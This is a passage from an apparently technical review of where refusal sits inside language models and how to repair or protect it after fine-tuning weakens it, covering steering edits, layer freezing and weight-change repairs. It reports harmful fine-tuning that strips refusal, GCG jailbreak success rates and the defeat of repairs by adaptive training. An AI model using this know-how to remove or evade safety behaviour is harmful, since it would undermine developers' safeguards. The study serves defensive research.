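Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the study on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that answers without reasoning first. It complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Again, a late mixture-of-experts block increased refusal (a score of +10.2, in the last layer) and an attention block reduced it (−10.2). This time the attention block was seven layers earlier. The method without gradients had shown almost no contribution from attention, so a researcher who used only that method would have missed this block.

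The relative side effects were also similar in Qwen. Damping the opposing block left perplexity unchanged, while amplifying the writer raised it by 20%. But the paper doesn't report whether damping restored refusal. Amplifying a whole band of writing blocks raised refusal by 24 points, to 59%, before the gains stopped. Beyond three times the normal strength, the model's output became incoherent.

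The researchers attribute the limited effect to Qwen's lack of a shared expert that could be amplified cleanly. Their Sarvam results cast doubt on this explanation, because tripling Sarvam's shared expert recovered no refusals and raised perplexity almost 24-fold. The difference between the models may have another cause. The finding that repeated steering works while a single addition fades is also limited to Sarvam, because the researchers did not test it in Qwen.

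### When location makes a difference

Location mattered most when the edit could only scale or delete components, not train them. Deleting located rows produced far more refusal than deleting random ones, because few rows oppose refusal strongly. The advantage shrank when researchers trained the weights instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, training located components mostly had a stronger effect than training the lowest-scoring ones, but usually also caused more over-refusal. Compared with training all the MLP output weights, it most clearly improved selectivity, but the improvement was large in only one category. A developer with too little computing power to train an edit therefore has more reason to search for the right components than one who can train.

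The location of an edit did not predict its side effects in any of these studies. Sarvam's writer and its opposing block had attribution scores of nearly the same size in the same layer, but only one could be changed with little damage. The rows that Eswar and colleagues selected raised refusal of crime requests to over 90%, but deleting them removed much of the model's ability to do arithmetic. Developers can use attribution to list candidates, but they have to make each edit at several strengths and measure its side effects before choosing between them.

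## Repairing refusal that fine-tuning has weakened

Most of the edits described so far strengthened refusal in models that had not been changed since their release. Companies often fine-tune these models, for example on medical or legal text, and this can weaken refusal even when the new data contain nothing harmful. To repair refusal, a developer could edit the site where it was located in the original model, or locate it again in the fine-tuned one. Under premise 4, the choice makes no difference because the site stays the same. The developer could also look for the weights that fine-tuning damaged and edit those.

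### How much harmless training weakens refusal

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They used three versions of each model: the released one, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. The extra training had reduced harmful compliance to 0% on their test prompts. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the Llama versions answered 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% of the harmful prompts, in that order, and the Qwen versions answered 63.6%, 72.4% and 67.5%.

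The Llama version that reached 85.7% also lost 14 points on a broad knowledge test, so the training had damaged more than refusal. Qwen is the better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because the version that reached 72.4% lost only 3 points on the same test. The method of fine-tuning also mattered. With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, the released Llama answered only 2.4% of the harmful prompts after 100 examples, although this rose to 44.8% after 5,000.

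Harmless training doesn't always weaken refusal. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on written-out solutions to mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. It did not rise in Qwen2.5-14B or Ministral 3 3B, and it fell from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B.

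### What changes inside the model

To find the damage, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusal was to small changes in the weights. For one harmful prompt, let g be the gradient of a refusal's log-probability with respect to the weights in one matrix. If those weights move a small distance d along a direction v of length 1, the log-probability changes by about d(g · v). The sharpness of the Fisher curvature, their measure of sensitivity, is

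λ = the largest value, over all directions v, of the average of (g · v)²

where the average covers 100 harmful prompts. If λ is large, some small change to the matrix would affect refusal strongly.

Guo and colleagues calculated λ for the second MLP matrix in each layer. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, λ fell in the middle layers but rose to 11.2 times its original value in the last one. The same small step along the most sensitive direction would therefore change the log-probability about 3.3 times as much as before (the square root of 11.2). In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, λ in the last layer rose to only 1.2 times its original value. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the late MLP blocks that turn harm recognition into refusal.

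However, λ may also rise because the model has stopped refusing. Suppose a refusal depends on a single token with probability p. The gradient of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.6 when p is 0.4. Curvature is therefore lower when the model refuses confidently. This could explain part of the rise in the last layer, though not the fall in the middle ones. High curvature in the last layer could be a result of the damage, so it doesn't show that this layer is the place to repair.

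Guo and colleagues also converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores. The refusal signal survived fine-tuning, since the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher, outweighing it. The 96.9% from the patching experiment discussed earlier doesn't show where the damage was, because copying the whole final-layer state would restore the refusal margin wherever it was.

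Training on just ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Starting the answer with words such as "I'm sorry" lowered harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training. These results support the view that the model still recognises harm, but neither repair used the location that the researchers had found. The researchers did not try training only the last MLP block, or compare that with training only another block.

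They also did not measure over-refusal, which a few examples of refusing could easily cause. In two of the models with the most safety training, the 50-example repair lowered accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions by 11 and 13 points. Still, a repair that depends on knowing where refusal is located has to do better than this simple one to justify the extra work.

### Whether located components move

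Ordinary training can change which components a behaviour depends on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification. Throughout training, they located the circuit for the task, meaning the connections between components that affected the output most. They measured movement as

circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect before training − effect now|

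where a connection's effect is the change in the output when the researchers patch it. They also rescaled the distance so that they could compare tasks.

The circuits changed considerably, even for a task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks. This may be partly because the distance is a sum and each layer has many attention heads but only one MLP block. Attention circuits also varied more when the researchers located them using different samples of the same data.

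Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in the current weights is an outdated guide to the weights that training will produce, and argue that localization methods should instead predict how the circuit will change. Their tasks did not include refusal, and their main results concern the behaviour that training was meant to improve. A company that trains a model on medical text isn't trying to change refusal, so the refusal circuit may change less. If the difference between attention and MLP blocks holds for refusal, an old map of the MLP blocks that write refusal should stay accurate for longer than one of the attention blocks that recognise harm.

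### Adding the original direction back

A repair method called SPECTRA, introduced in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, combines information from before and after fine-tuning. It takes the refusal direction r from the original model and uses it to edit one layer of the fine-tuned model. The edit needs no training. It changes the matrix W that produces the output of the attention block, the MLP block or both:

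new W = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Π is a projection that keeps the dimensions in which W's output is largest on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. If h is the block's original output, then

new output = h + α (r · Πh) r

The edit therefore amplifies what the block already adds along r. Suppose r · Πh is 4 on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a harmless one. With α = 0.1, the edit adds 0.4r to the first output and 0.05r to the second. It therefore acts mainly on harmful inputs, but it does little when the block adds little along r in response to a harmful request. If r · Πh is negative, the edit pushes the model away from refusing.

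The researchers attribute this selectivity partly to Π. In the Llama models, however, Π keeps between half and three quarters of the dimensions, so it excludes fairly little. Their measurements suggest the direction matters more. At the last token of the prompt, the edit distinguished strongly between harmful and harmless prompts when they used the original model's direction, but only weakly when they used the fine-tuned model's direction with the same Π.

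They tested SPECTRA on five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows which layer the selection procedure took the refusal direction from before and after fine-tuning, and then attack success before and after the repair. GCG is the automated attack that Chu and colleagues also used. The last column covers harmful requests from the model's own field, such as medicine.

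| Model | Layer of refusal direction | GCG success | Harmful requests in the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 14 → 13 | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 14 → 12 | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 14 → 12 | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 31 → 21 | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 31 → 31 | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The selected layer changed in four of the five models, though refusal itself may have moved less than the selected layer did. The procedure picks the best of many candidate directions using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so when several candidates are about equally good, the choice of layer can come down to chance. The size of the change also didn't predict how well the repair worked. It worked very well in both Gemma models, although the layer moved by ten in one and stayed the same in the other.

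On 1,000 ordinary instructions, over-refusal changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. These instructions came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless prompts for computing the refusal direction. Few of the instructions would resemble a harmful request, so the test provides little evidence about over-refusal on harmless questions with alarming wording.

In the medical Llama model, the attention and MLP blocks at layer 13 added about a quarter less along the refusal direction than they had in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from changes in the layer's inputs rather than its weights, so fine-tuning must have changed something in earlier layers. SPECTRA made up for the loss at layer 13 without correcting its source. This is the clearest example here of a repair that worked somewhere other than where the damage occurred.

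### Which direction to add, and at which layer

In the same medical model, the researchers tested the refusal directions of the original and fine-tuned models at both models' layers. For this test they left out Π and applied the edit to the full matrices. They also tried the difference between the two directions. Without an edit, GCG succeeded 31% of the time.

| Direction | GCG success, edit at layer 13 (fine-tuned model's) | GCG success, edit at layer 14 (original model's) |
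|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 4% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 25% | 27% |
| Fine-tuned minus original | 4% | 18% |

Finding the layer again in the fine-tuned model helped considerably, but recomputing the direction did not, so the best edit used the original model's direction at the new layer. Computing both from the fine-tuned model reduced attacks only to 25%, while taking both from the original model reduced them to 20%.

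The advantage of the new layer depends heavily on this one attack. When the researchers instead varied how the software picks tokens and removed the chat template, the original direction reduced attack success from 18.4% to 10.8% at layer 13 and to 11.6% at layer 14. With the template, both edits raised attack success slightly, from 1.4% to 2.8% and 3.2%.

The test also covers only two neighbouring layers of one model, with no other layers as controls. Layers 11 and 12 might have worked as well as layer 13, in which case the gain might have come from editing earlier in the network rather than from finding where refusal had moved.

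### Layers chosen before fine-tuning

Another repair method relies entirely on the original model. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model and can't rule out that some will include harmful examples in their data. Before the customer's training, they multiply all the attention and MLP weights in one layer by 1 + a and then by 1 − a, and calculate

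layer score = (refusals with the layer strengthened − refusals with it weakened) / a

Each layer is scored with a = 0.1 and a = 0.2, and the higher score is kept. The score is positive if strengthening the layer increases refusal and negative if it reduces refusal. With a = 0.1, a score of +200 corresponds to 20 more refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 scored +200 and layer 12 scored −185. Measures that ignore the sign would give these two layers similar values, although strengthening them has opposite effects.

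These scores come from harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill time. They therefore measure how a layer affects over-refusal, which may differ from its effect on the refusal of harmful requests.

After the customer fine-tunes the model, Zhang and colleagues train a LoRA add-on in the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They switch it on only when a prompt's activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. In their main test, a tenth of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful and the rest taught Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews. The repair reduced unsafe answers from 11.4% to 0%, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at 92.4%.

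To check the choice of layers, they trained the add-on in other layers instead. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Highest score only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Lowest score only | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest and lowest | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Other layers | 0.9% | 0.2% |

In Mistral, training other layers removed almost all the unsafe answers, so choosing layers by score made practically no difference. In Qwen, the chosen layers did better, but the model gave few unsafe answers even before repair. Accuracy on the reviews was nearly the same whichever layers Zhang and colleagues trained. They do not state how many other layers they used, so the two sets of layers may differ in size.

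The switch seems to matter more than the choice of layers for preserving what the customer taught the model. Accuracy on news classification was 84.3% with the switch but only 72.7% when the add-on was always active, even though the repair was confined to two layers. The repair reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests in Zulu only from 66.8% to 61.5%. The switch depends on activations that reveal harm, so a small effect is unsurprising if the model barely recognises harm in Zulu, as Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra found for the models they tested.

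Other ranking methods would have selected a different set of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five layers that Zhang and colleagues' method ranked highest included two of the top five from one alternative method and none from two others. Two sets of five layers drawn at random from the model's 32 would share about 0.8 layers on average. A developer therefore can't treat any one of these rankings as the definitive account of where safety is located.

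### Layers chosen after a trial run

Zhu and colleagues locate refusal after fine-tuning, but use the result to prevent damage in a second training run. They first fine-tune a model on reasoning data without protection. At each layer, they then divide the change in activations from the original model on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones. The ratio peaked at layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layers 20 to 26 in Qwen2.5-3B. In both models, a probe still classified harmful prompts with about 98% accuracy, so fine-tuning had left harm recognition intact.

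They then start again from the original model and add a penalty to the training:

loss = loss on the reasoning data + γ × average of d² over the chosen layers

d = (h_new − h_original) · s

Here s is the direction that separates refusing from complying in the original model, so d is how far training has moved the activations along s. The penalty discourages only this movement. It needs no safety examples during training, though computing s requires examples of refusing and complying.

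In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising the five located layers reduced harmful compliance from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the original model's 13.3%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, penalising the seven located layers only reduced it from 20.3% to 18.7%. The activations in those layers stayed in place, but those in later layers still moved about as far as they had without the penalty. When the researchers extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, harmful compliance fell to 10.0%, the same as in the original model. Penalising more layers didn't always help, though. In the larger model, extending the penalty to layer 23 raised harmful compliance from 11.3% to 19.3%.

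For the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers counted 270 of 300 responses as refusals, but in 181 of these the model had become stuck in repetitive reasoning, and 56 of those 181 contained some harmful content. With the narrower penalty, the model got stuck in 81 responses. Much of the apparent gain in refusal may therefore come from responses in which the model never reached an answer.

In the larger model, the penalty seems to have worked partly by blocking the new style of reasoning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote out its reasoning for 60% of the harmful prompts, but with the penalty it did so for only 18%. The responses that included reasoning were about as likely to be harmful as before (42% against 39%). The model could still reason, since its scores on reasoning tests stayed close to the original model's.

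The differences between layers may also be partly due to chance. Zhu and colleagues tried six values of γ between 0.01 and 5 with the wider site in the smaller model. Harmful compliance varied between 7.7% and 18.0% with no clear pattern, and each result came from one training run. A difference of 8 points between two sets of layers is therefore weak evidence that one set is better. Zhu and colleagues also did not test a random direction or an equally large set of layers elsewhere, and they did not measure over-refusal.

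### Whether to locate refusal again

Layer scores from before fine-tuning can still be good enough to guide a repair. Zhang and colleagues used scores from the original Llama-3.1-8B to repair a copy after fine-tuning had updated all its weights. After the repair, only 1.1% of the copy's answers were unsafe, compared with 47.7% and 51.1% under two other defences. But training other layers worked almost as well in their comparisons on Qwen and Mistral, so this success may show that the repair works even with inaccurate scores, rather than that the original scores were still accurate.

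Researchers compared the old and new locations using the same repair in only one of the models here, the medical Llama model. The result favours finding the layer again while keeping the original direction, but one model and two neighbouring layers are too little to support a general rule. A better test would apply the same edit at the old layer, the new layer and several others in many fine-tuned models.

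Until someone runs that test, a developer may as well check both layers, because locating refusal again takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues scored all 32 layers of Llama in 22 minutes, and Zhu and colleagues needed about two GPU-hours for their measurements, not counting the trial run. Keeping a copy of the original model also makes sense, because its refusal direction may work better than one computed after fine-tuning.

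## Freezing the located layers during fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could also use location to prevent damage. It could freeze the layers that carry refusal, leaving their weights unchanged during training, and let the customer's data change the rest. Refusal would then survive as long as training can't disable it by changing other parts of the model, but that assumption can fail even if researchers have located refusal correctly. In the toy model described earlier, strengthening the opposing component stopped refusal although both writers stayed the same.

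### Freezing individual weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested this idea on Llama-2-7B-chat. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights were critical for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. (The paper calls them "neurons", but they are single entries in the weight matrices.)

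They then fine-tuned the model on harmless examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights that mattered most for refusal. They froze far more than 3%. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered without a recognisable refusal phrase.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
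| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing made a clear difference only when fine-tuning used ten examples. Even that difference may have little to do with where the frozen weights were, because freezing any large set of weights leaves fewer for training to change, and Wei and colleagues did not freeze an equal number of random weights for comparison. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights, but did not look for them.

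### Freezing a band of middle layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, froze whole layers instead. They compared how the model's internal vectors for malicious and normal questions change from layer to layer, and found a few adjacent middle layers that were crucial for telling the two apart. They then scaled the weights of candidate layers and used the effect on over-refusal to set the exact boundaries. This gave layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, both of which have 32 layers.

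Their method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes this band of layers and trains the rest. They tested it on ordinary instruction data and on backdoor data, which teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger. SPPFT preserved most of the refusal that full fine-tuning destroyed. Its models performed about as well on their new tasks as fully fine-tuned ones and needed less computation to train.

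Wei and colleagues also used harmless data, but they saw refusal collapse. They froze scattered weights rather than whole layers, and their training differed too, so we can't tell from the two papers which difference mattered.

Other methods use the location of refusal to protect it without freezing a band of layers. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the neurons used for safety from those that support general abilities, so that later fine-tuning interferes less with refusal. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the activations of safety-sensitive layers to find training examples that would weaken refusal, and removes them before training. This method depends less on where the damage would occur, because it uses the layers only to identify risky examples.

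### Finding how deep the damage goes

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests freezing under harder conditions. The researchers fine-tuned six chat models from four families on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models had refused at least 91% of harmful test prompts, but after fine-tuning on 100 examples they refused at most 6%.

To locate the damage, the researchers ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's whole residual stream with the original's, for every token of the prompt and again at every step of the answer. The damaged model's layers up to that point then had no influence on the answer, while the later layers kept whatever damage they had. The researchers repeated this at different depths and defined

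recovery depth = first tested layer at which refusal reaches half the level that patching the last layer gives

Refusal returned abruptly as patching moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of prompts, layer 15 on 77% to 91%, and layer 18 on 90% to 93%. Ranges here and below cover repeated training runs, usually three. Across the six models, the average recovery depth ranged from 47% to 81% of the way through the network.

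Copying a whole residual stream can restore refusal for reasons unrelated to its content, so the researchers also copied states that the original Llama had produced for other prompts. States from harmless prompts never restored more than 10% refusal. States from a different harmful prompt restored about half in the middle layers and nearly all of it at layer 27. Recovery therefore depended on what the copied states contained.

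Fine-tuning had also changed Llama's later layers, but they still produced a refusal when given a clean state at layer 15. The changes that mattered therefore seemed to be in the earlier layers, so those were the obvious layers to protect. However, the recovery depth did not consistently match the layer where the original model last writes the refusal direction. Ablations placed that layer deeper than the recovery depth in two models and shallower in two others.

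After the damage, the researchers' probe could still detect the harm signal, but its scores had shifted, which made the signal hard to use. With its original threshold, the probe classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. A repair that switches on when the harm signal crosses a fixed threshold could therefore fail even though the signal is still there. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts helped in many cases but made some worse.

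### Training again with those layers frozen

The researchers next froze every layer up to the estimated recovery depth and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the end of the network. They measured refusal by looking for refusal phrases in fluent answers, and judged whether answers were unsafe with a classifier, Llama Guard 3.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal after, located layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, other layers frozen |
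|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

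Freezing the located layers preserved no more refusal than unrestricted training did, as measured by refusal phrases. Freezing other layers gave refusal rates of 0% to 7%. The result was the same on Llama when the researchers trained all the unfrozen weights directly instead of using LoRA.

The classifier's judgements are less discouraging. Freezing the located layers made unsafe answers less common in all six models, though only slightly in Llama. Freezing other layers had little effect in most models. Garbled text did not explain the improvement. Of 1,800 answers from the models with frozen layers, 30% contained no refusal phrase but were judged safe, up from 7% without freezing. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program that steals a company's data, for example, Llama repeated the request and called it illegal and unethical. A person would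 probably count that as a refusal, so the near-zero figures overstate the failure. Still, with the located layers frozen, at least 23% of each model's answers were unsafe, compared with at most 9% before the harmful training.

The control is also weaker for the deeper freezes, because the two sets of frozen layers overlap. They share only 4 of 18 layers in Llama but 32 of 40 in Yi, so the comparison in Yi mostly tests whether it matters if the eight trainable layers are at the end of the network or the beginning.

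The researchers also tested the bands that Li and colleagues had published for four models, using full fine-tuning on the same kind of harmful data. The models refused at least 93% of harmful prompts before training and at most 19% afterwards. Freezing the published band was not clearly better than freezing an equally wide band higher up in any of the four models. The original results came from different data, so this doesn't contradict them. Freezing the band may limit the incidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning without protecting against examples that directly teach the model to comply.

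Freezing only a middle band of layers also leaves the early layers trainable, so fine-tuning can still change the input to the frozen layers. When the researchers froze everything except the first four layers, refusal still fell to between 0% and 32% across their six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Freezing the middle layers is therefore not enough to protect refusal.

### Where the damage went

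With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama's recovery depth moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Some upward movement was inevitable, because the frozen layers were identical in the original and damaged models and copying states between the two models at those layers could not change anything. In the other five models, the new depth was only two to nine layers above the frozen part. In Tulu, for example, it moved from layer 15 to layer 17.

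Llama's shift is more informative because it went ten layers beyond the frozen ones. Training could have changed layers 18, 21 and 24, but patching at those layers restored almost no refusal. Copying states the other way, from the damaged model into the original, pointed to the same late region. At layers 28, 30 and 31 it stopped refusal completely, while copying states from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left most refusal in place.

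The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama with different numbers of frozen layers.

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in three training runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |

Freezing only the first six layers did not move the damage, because layer 15 was still trainable. The damage shifted sharply when the frozen layers covered the original recovery depth. As the researchers froze more layers, the total change to the weights fell to 55% of its size in unrestricted training, but the average change to each trainable matrix rose to 157% of its unrestricted size.

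In the unrestricted run, the later layers could still refuse when they received a clean state. After the freeze, changes confined to those layers were enough to stop refusal. The recovery depth correctly located the damage from the unrestricted run, but it did not predict where the damage would occur once the located layers were frozen. This is a layer-level form of the rerouting that Wei and colleagues had suggested, though the evidence for rerouting across many layers comes from one model.

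### When freezing does help

Freezing the right layers could preserve refusal when there are fewer harmful examples. The researchers compared the located and control freezes at smaller numbers of these examples. They chose the numbers separately for each model because some models needed more examples than others before refusal failed. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused after training.

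| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The Llama and OLMo-2-7B results are good evidence that location can matter for protection, since freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked much less well. In Yi, the choice of layers made little difference, as expected, because the two sets overlap. OLMo-2-13B is missing because it kept refusing after five and ten examples even without a freeze. On Llama, the protection still held at ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. Reporting results across a range of example counts is one of five checks the paper recommends for defences of this kind.

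A company is more likely to receive a mixture of useful and harmful data than purely harmful data. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, 5% of which were harmful. It then refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts with the located layers frozen, 2% to 6% with other layers frozen, and 0% to 10% with no layers frozen. With the located layers frozen, it still learned the customer's task. Its average loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without freezing. When 15% of the examples were harmful, refusal fell to between 8% and 14% even with the located layers frozen.

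Freezing worked when 5% of 100 examples were harmful, but it also worked when the data consisted of just five examples, all harmful. The number of harmful examples may therefore matter more than their share. If so, freezing could fail when 5% of 10,000 examples are harmful, since that is 500 harmful examples. The experiments never used more than 100 harmful examples, so they don't support a general limit of 5%.

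Freezing almost the whole network protected some models even after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. With only the last two layers trainable, OLMo-2-7B refused 33% to 50% of harmful prompts and OLMo-2-13B refused 71% to 78%. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73% and OLMo-2-13B refused 90% to 96%. Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi refused at most 13% in either case. But at most 3% of Qwen's answers were unsafe, so judging it by refusal phrases alone would again be misleading.

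Position still mattered under these extreme freezes. OLMo-2-13B refused 1% to 3% of harmful prompts when the researchers left only its first two layers trainable instead of its last two. A model with one or two trainable layers may also learn little of what a customer wants to teach it. The researchers measured that learning only for the 18-layer freeze on Llama, so they don't show whether the stricter freezes would be useful.

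### Removing the largest parts of the weight change

If freezing fails, a developer who still has the original model can try to undo the damage. The researchers first tried adding the original refusal direction back to the residual stream over groups of layers. In Llama, the best setting restored refusal on only 37% of harmful prompts. In Qwen, one setting restored refusal on 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original had refused none of them.

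The result in Llama may have been poor partly because fine-tuning had disturbed more than one direction. Copying only the main direction of the difference between the original and damaged states recovered at most 39% as much refusal as copying the whole state. In OLMo-2-13B the same step recovered 89% to 100%, so a repair along one direction might work there.

They had more success working on the weights. For each matrix that fine-tuning has changed, one can write the change as a sum:

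W_damaged − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction in the matrix's input (v) and adds to its output along one direction (u). The numbers σ give the sizes of the terms, with the largest first. The repair removes the two largest terms and keeps the rest:

W_repaired = W_damaged − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

The method treats every changed matrix the same way, so it doesn't require locating refusal. It does assume that the loss of refusal is concentrated in the largest parts of the change.

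The repaired Llama models refused 76% to 100% of harmful prompts, and the repaired Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen models refused all of them. Removing two random directions never brought refusal above 26%, but this control removed a much smaller part of the change. After training on purely harmful data, the two largest terms made up more than two thirds of the change in Llama, measured by squared size. Removing that much of the change in any other way might also have helped. The repaired models refused an average of 0.8% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, compared with 3.5% for the original models.

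These results came from short training runs that changed only the attention weights. When fine-tuning Llama also changed the MLP weights, the repair recovered 74% of the original level of refusal instead of 99%, and with longer training it recovered only 35%. Neither change was meant to defeat the repair, and an adversary who knows about the method can defeat it completely.

A developer would also have trouble knowing when the repair had failed without testing the model's answers. The researchers built a warning system that measured how evenly the change was spread across its terms, and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tuning runs. It flagged 3 of 14 failed repairs, and 10 of the 11 it missed came from ordinary training.

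Removing more terms restores more refusal but may also remove what the customer wanted the model to learn. In nine runs on Llama with mixed data, removing four terms restored refusal to at least 98%. One or two were enough in eight of these runs, but the researchers could not identify the smallest sufficient number in advance with the measures they tried. When they removed only that number, the model kept 98% of its improvement in predicting held-out answers but only 28% of its improvement in writing answers that resembled them.

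## What a safety patch to one module has to show

A developer who patches one module might claim just that the patch works, or also that it works better in that module than it would have elsewhere. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* lists five checks for defences that rely on localization, and other experiments suggest several more.

### Five checks

Someone who knows how a defence works should try to defeat it, because otherwise a developer may mistake resistance to accidental damage for resistance to deliberate damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the two largest parts of the weight change restored most refusals after short, ordinary fine-tuning runs, but none after training designed to defeat that repair. A company that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning needn't worry about such training, but its users can still adapt their prompts. The company should therefore rerun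 automated attacks on the patched model, as Chu, Sun and Weng did, instead of reusing prompts that worked on the old one.

Developers should report the range of conditions in which a patch works. Freezing the located layers protected Llama after ten harmful examples but not after 25, so either test alone would have been misleading. For an edit, the range should include different strengths. Doubling the output of Llama 3's located heads made the model safer, but quadrupling it made the model much less safe.

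Without tests on harmless prompts, a developer can mistake a model that refuses too much for a repaired one. One attempted repair of Qwen looked almost complete until researchers tested it on harmless prompts. Results from Canesse and colleagues show that the harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones. The team applied four steering methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on prompts similar to those it had wrongly answered.

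| Steering method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Same direction on every prompt (AST) | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| Only on prompts with certain activation patterns (CAST) | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Strength set by a harm signal (AdaSteer) | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Learned strength, meant to spare harmless prompts (AlphaSteer) | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

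With CAST, the knowledge score hardly changed, but the model refused 29% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 3%. The kind of resemblance also matters. With AlphaSteer, the model mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as a harmful one and seldom refused those that shared only its alarming words, so a test using only the second kind would have missed most of these refusals.

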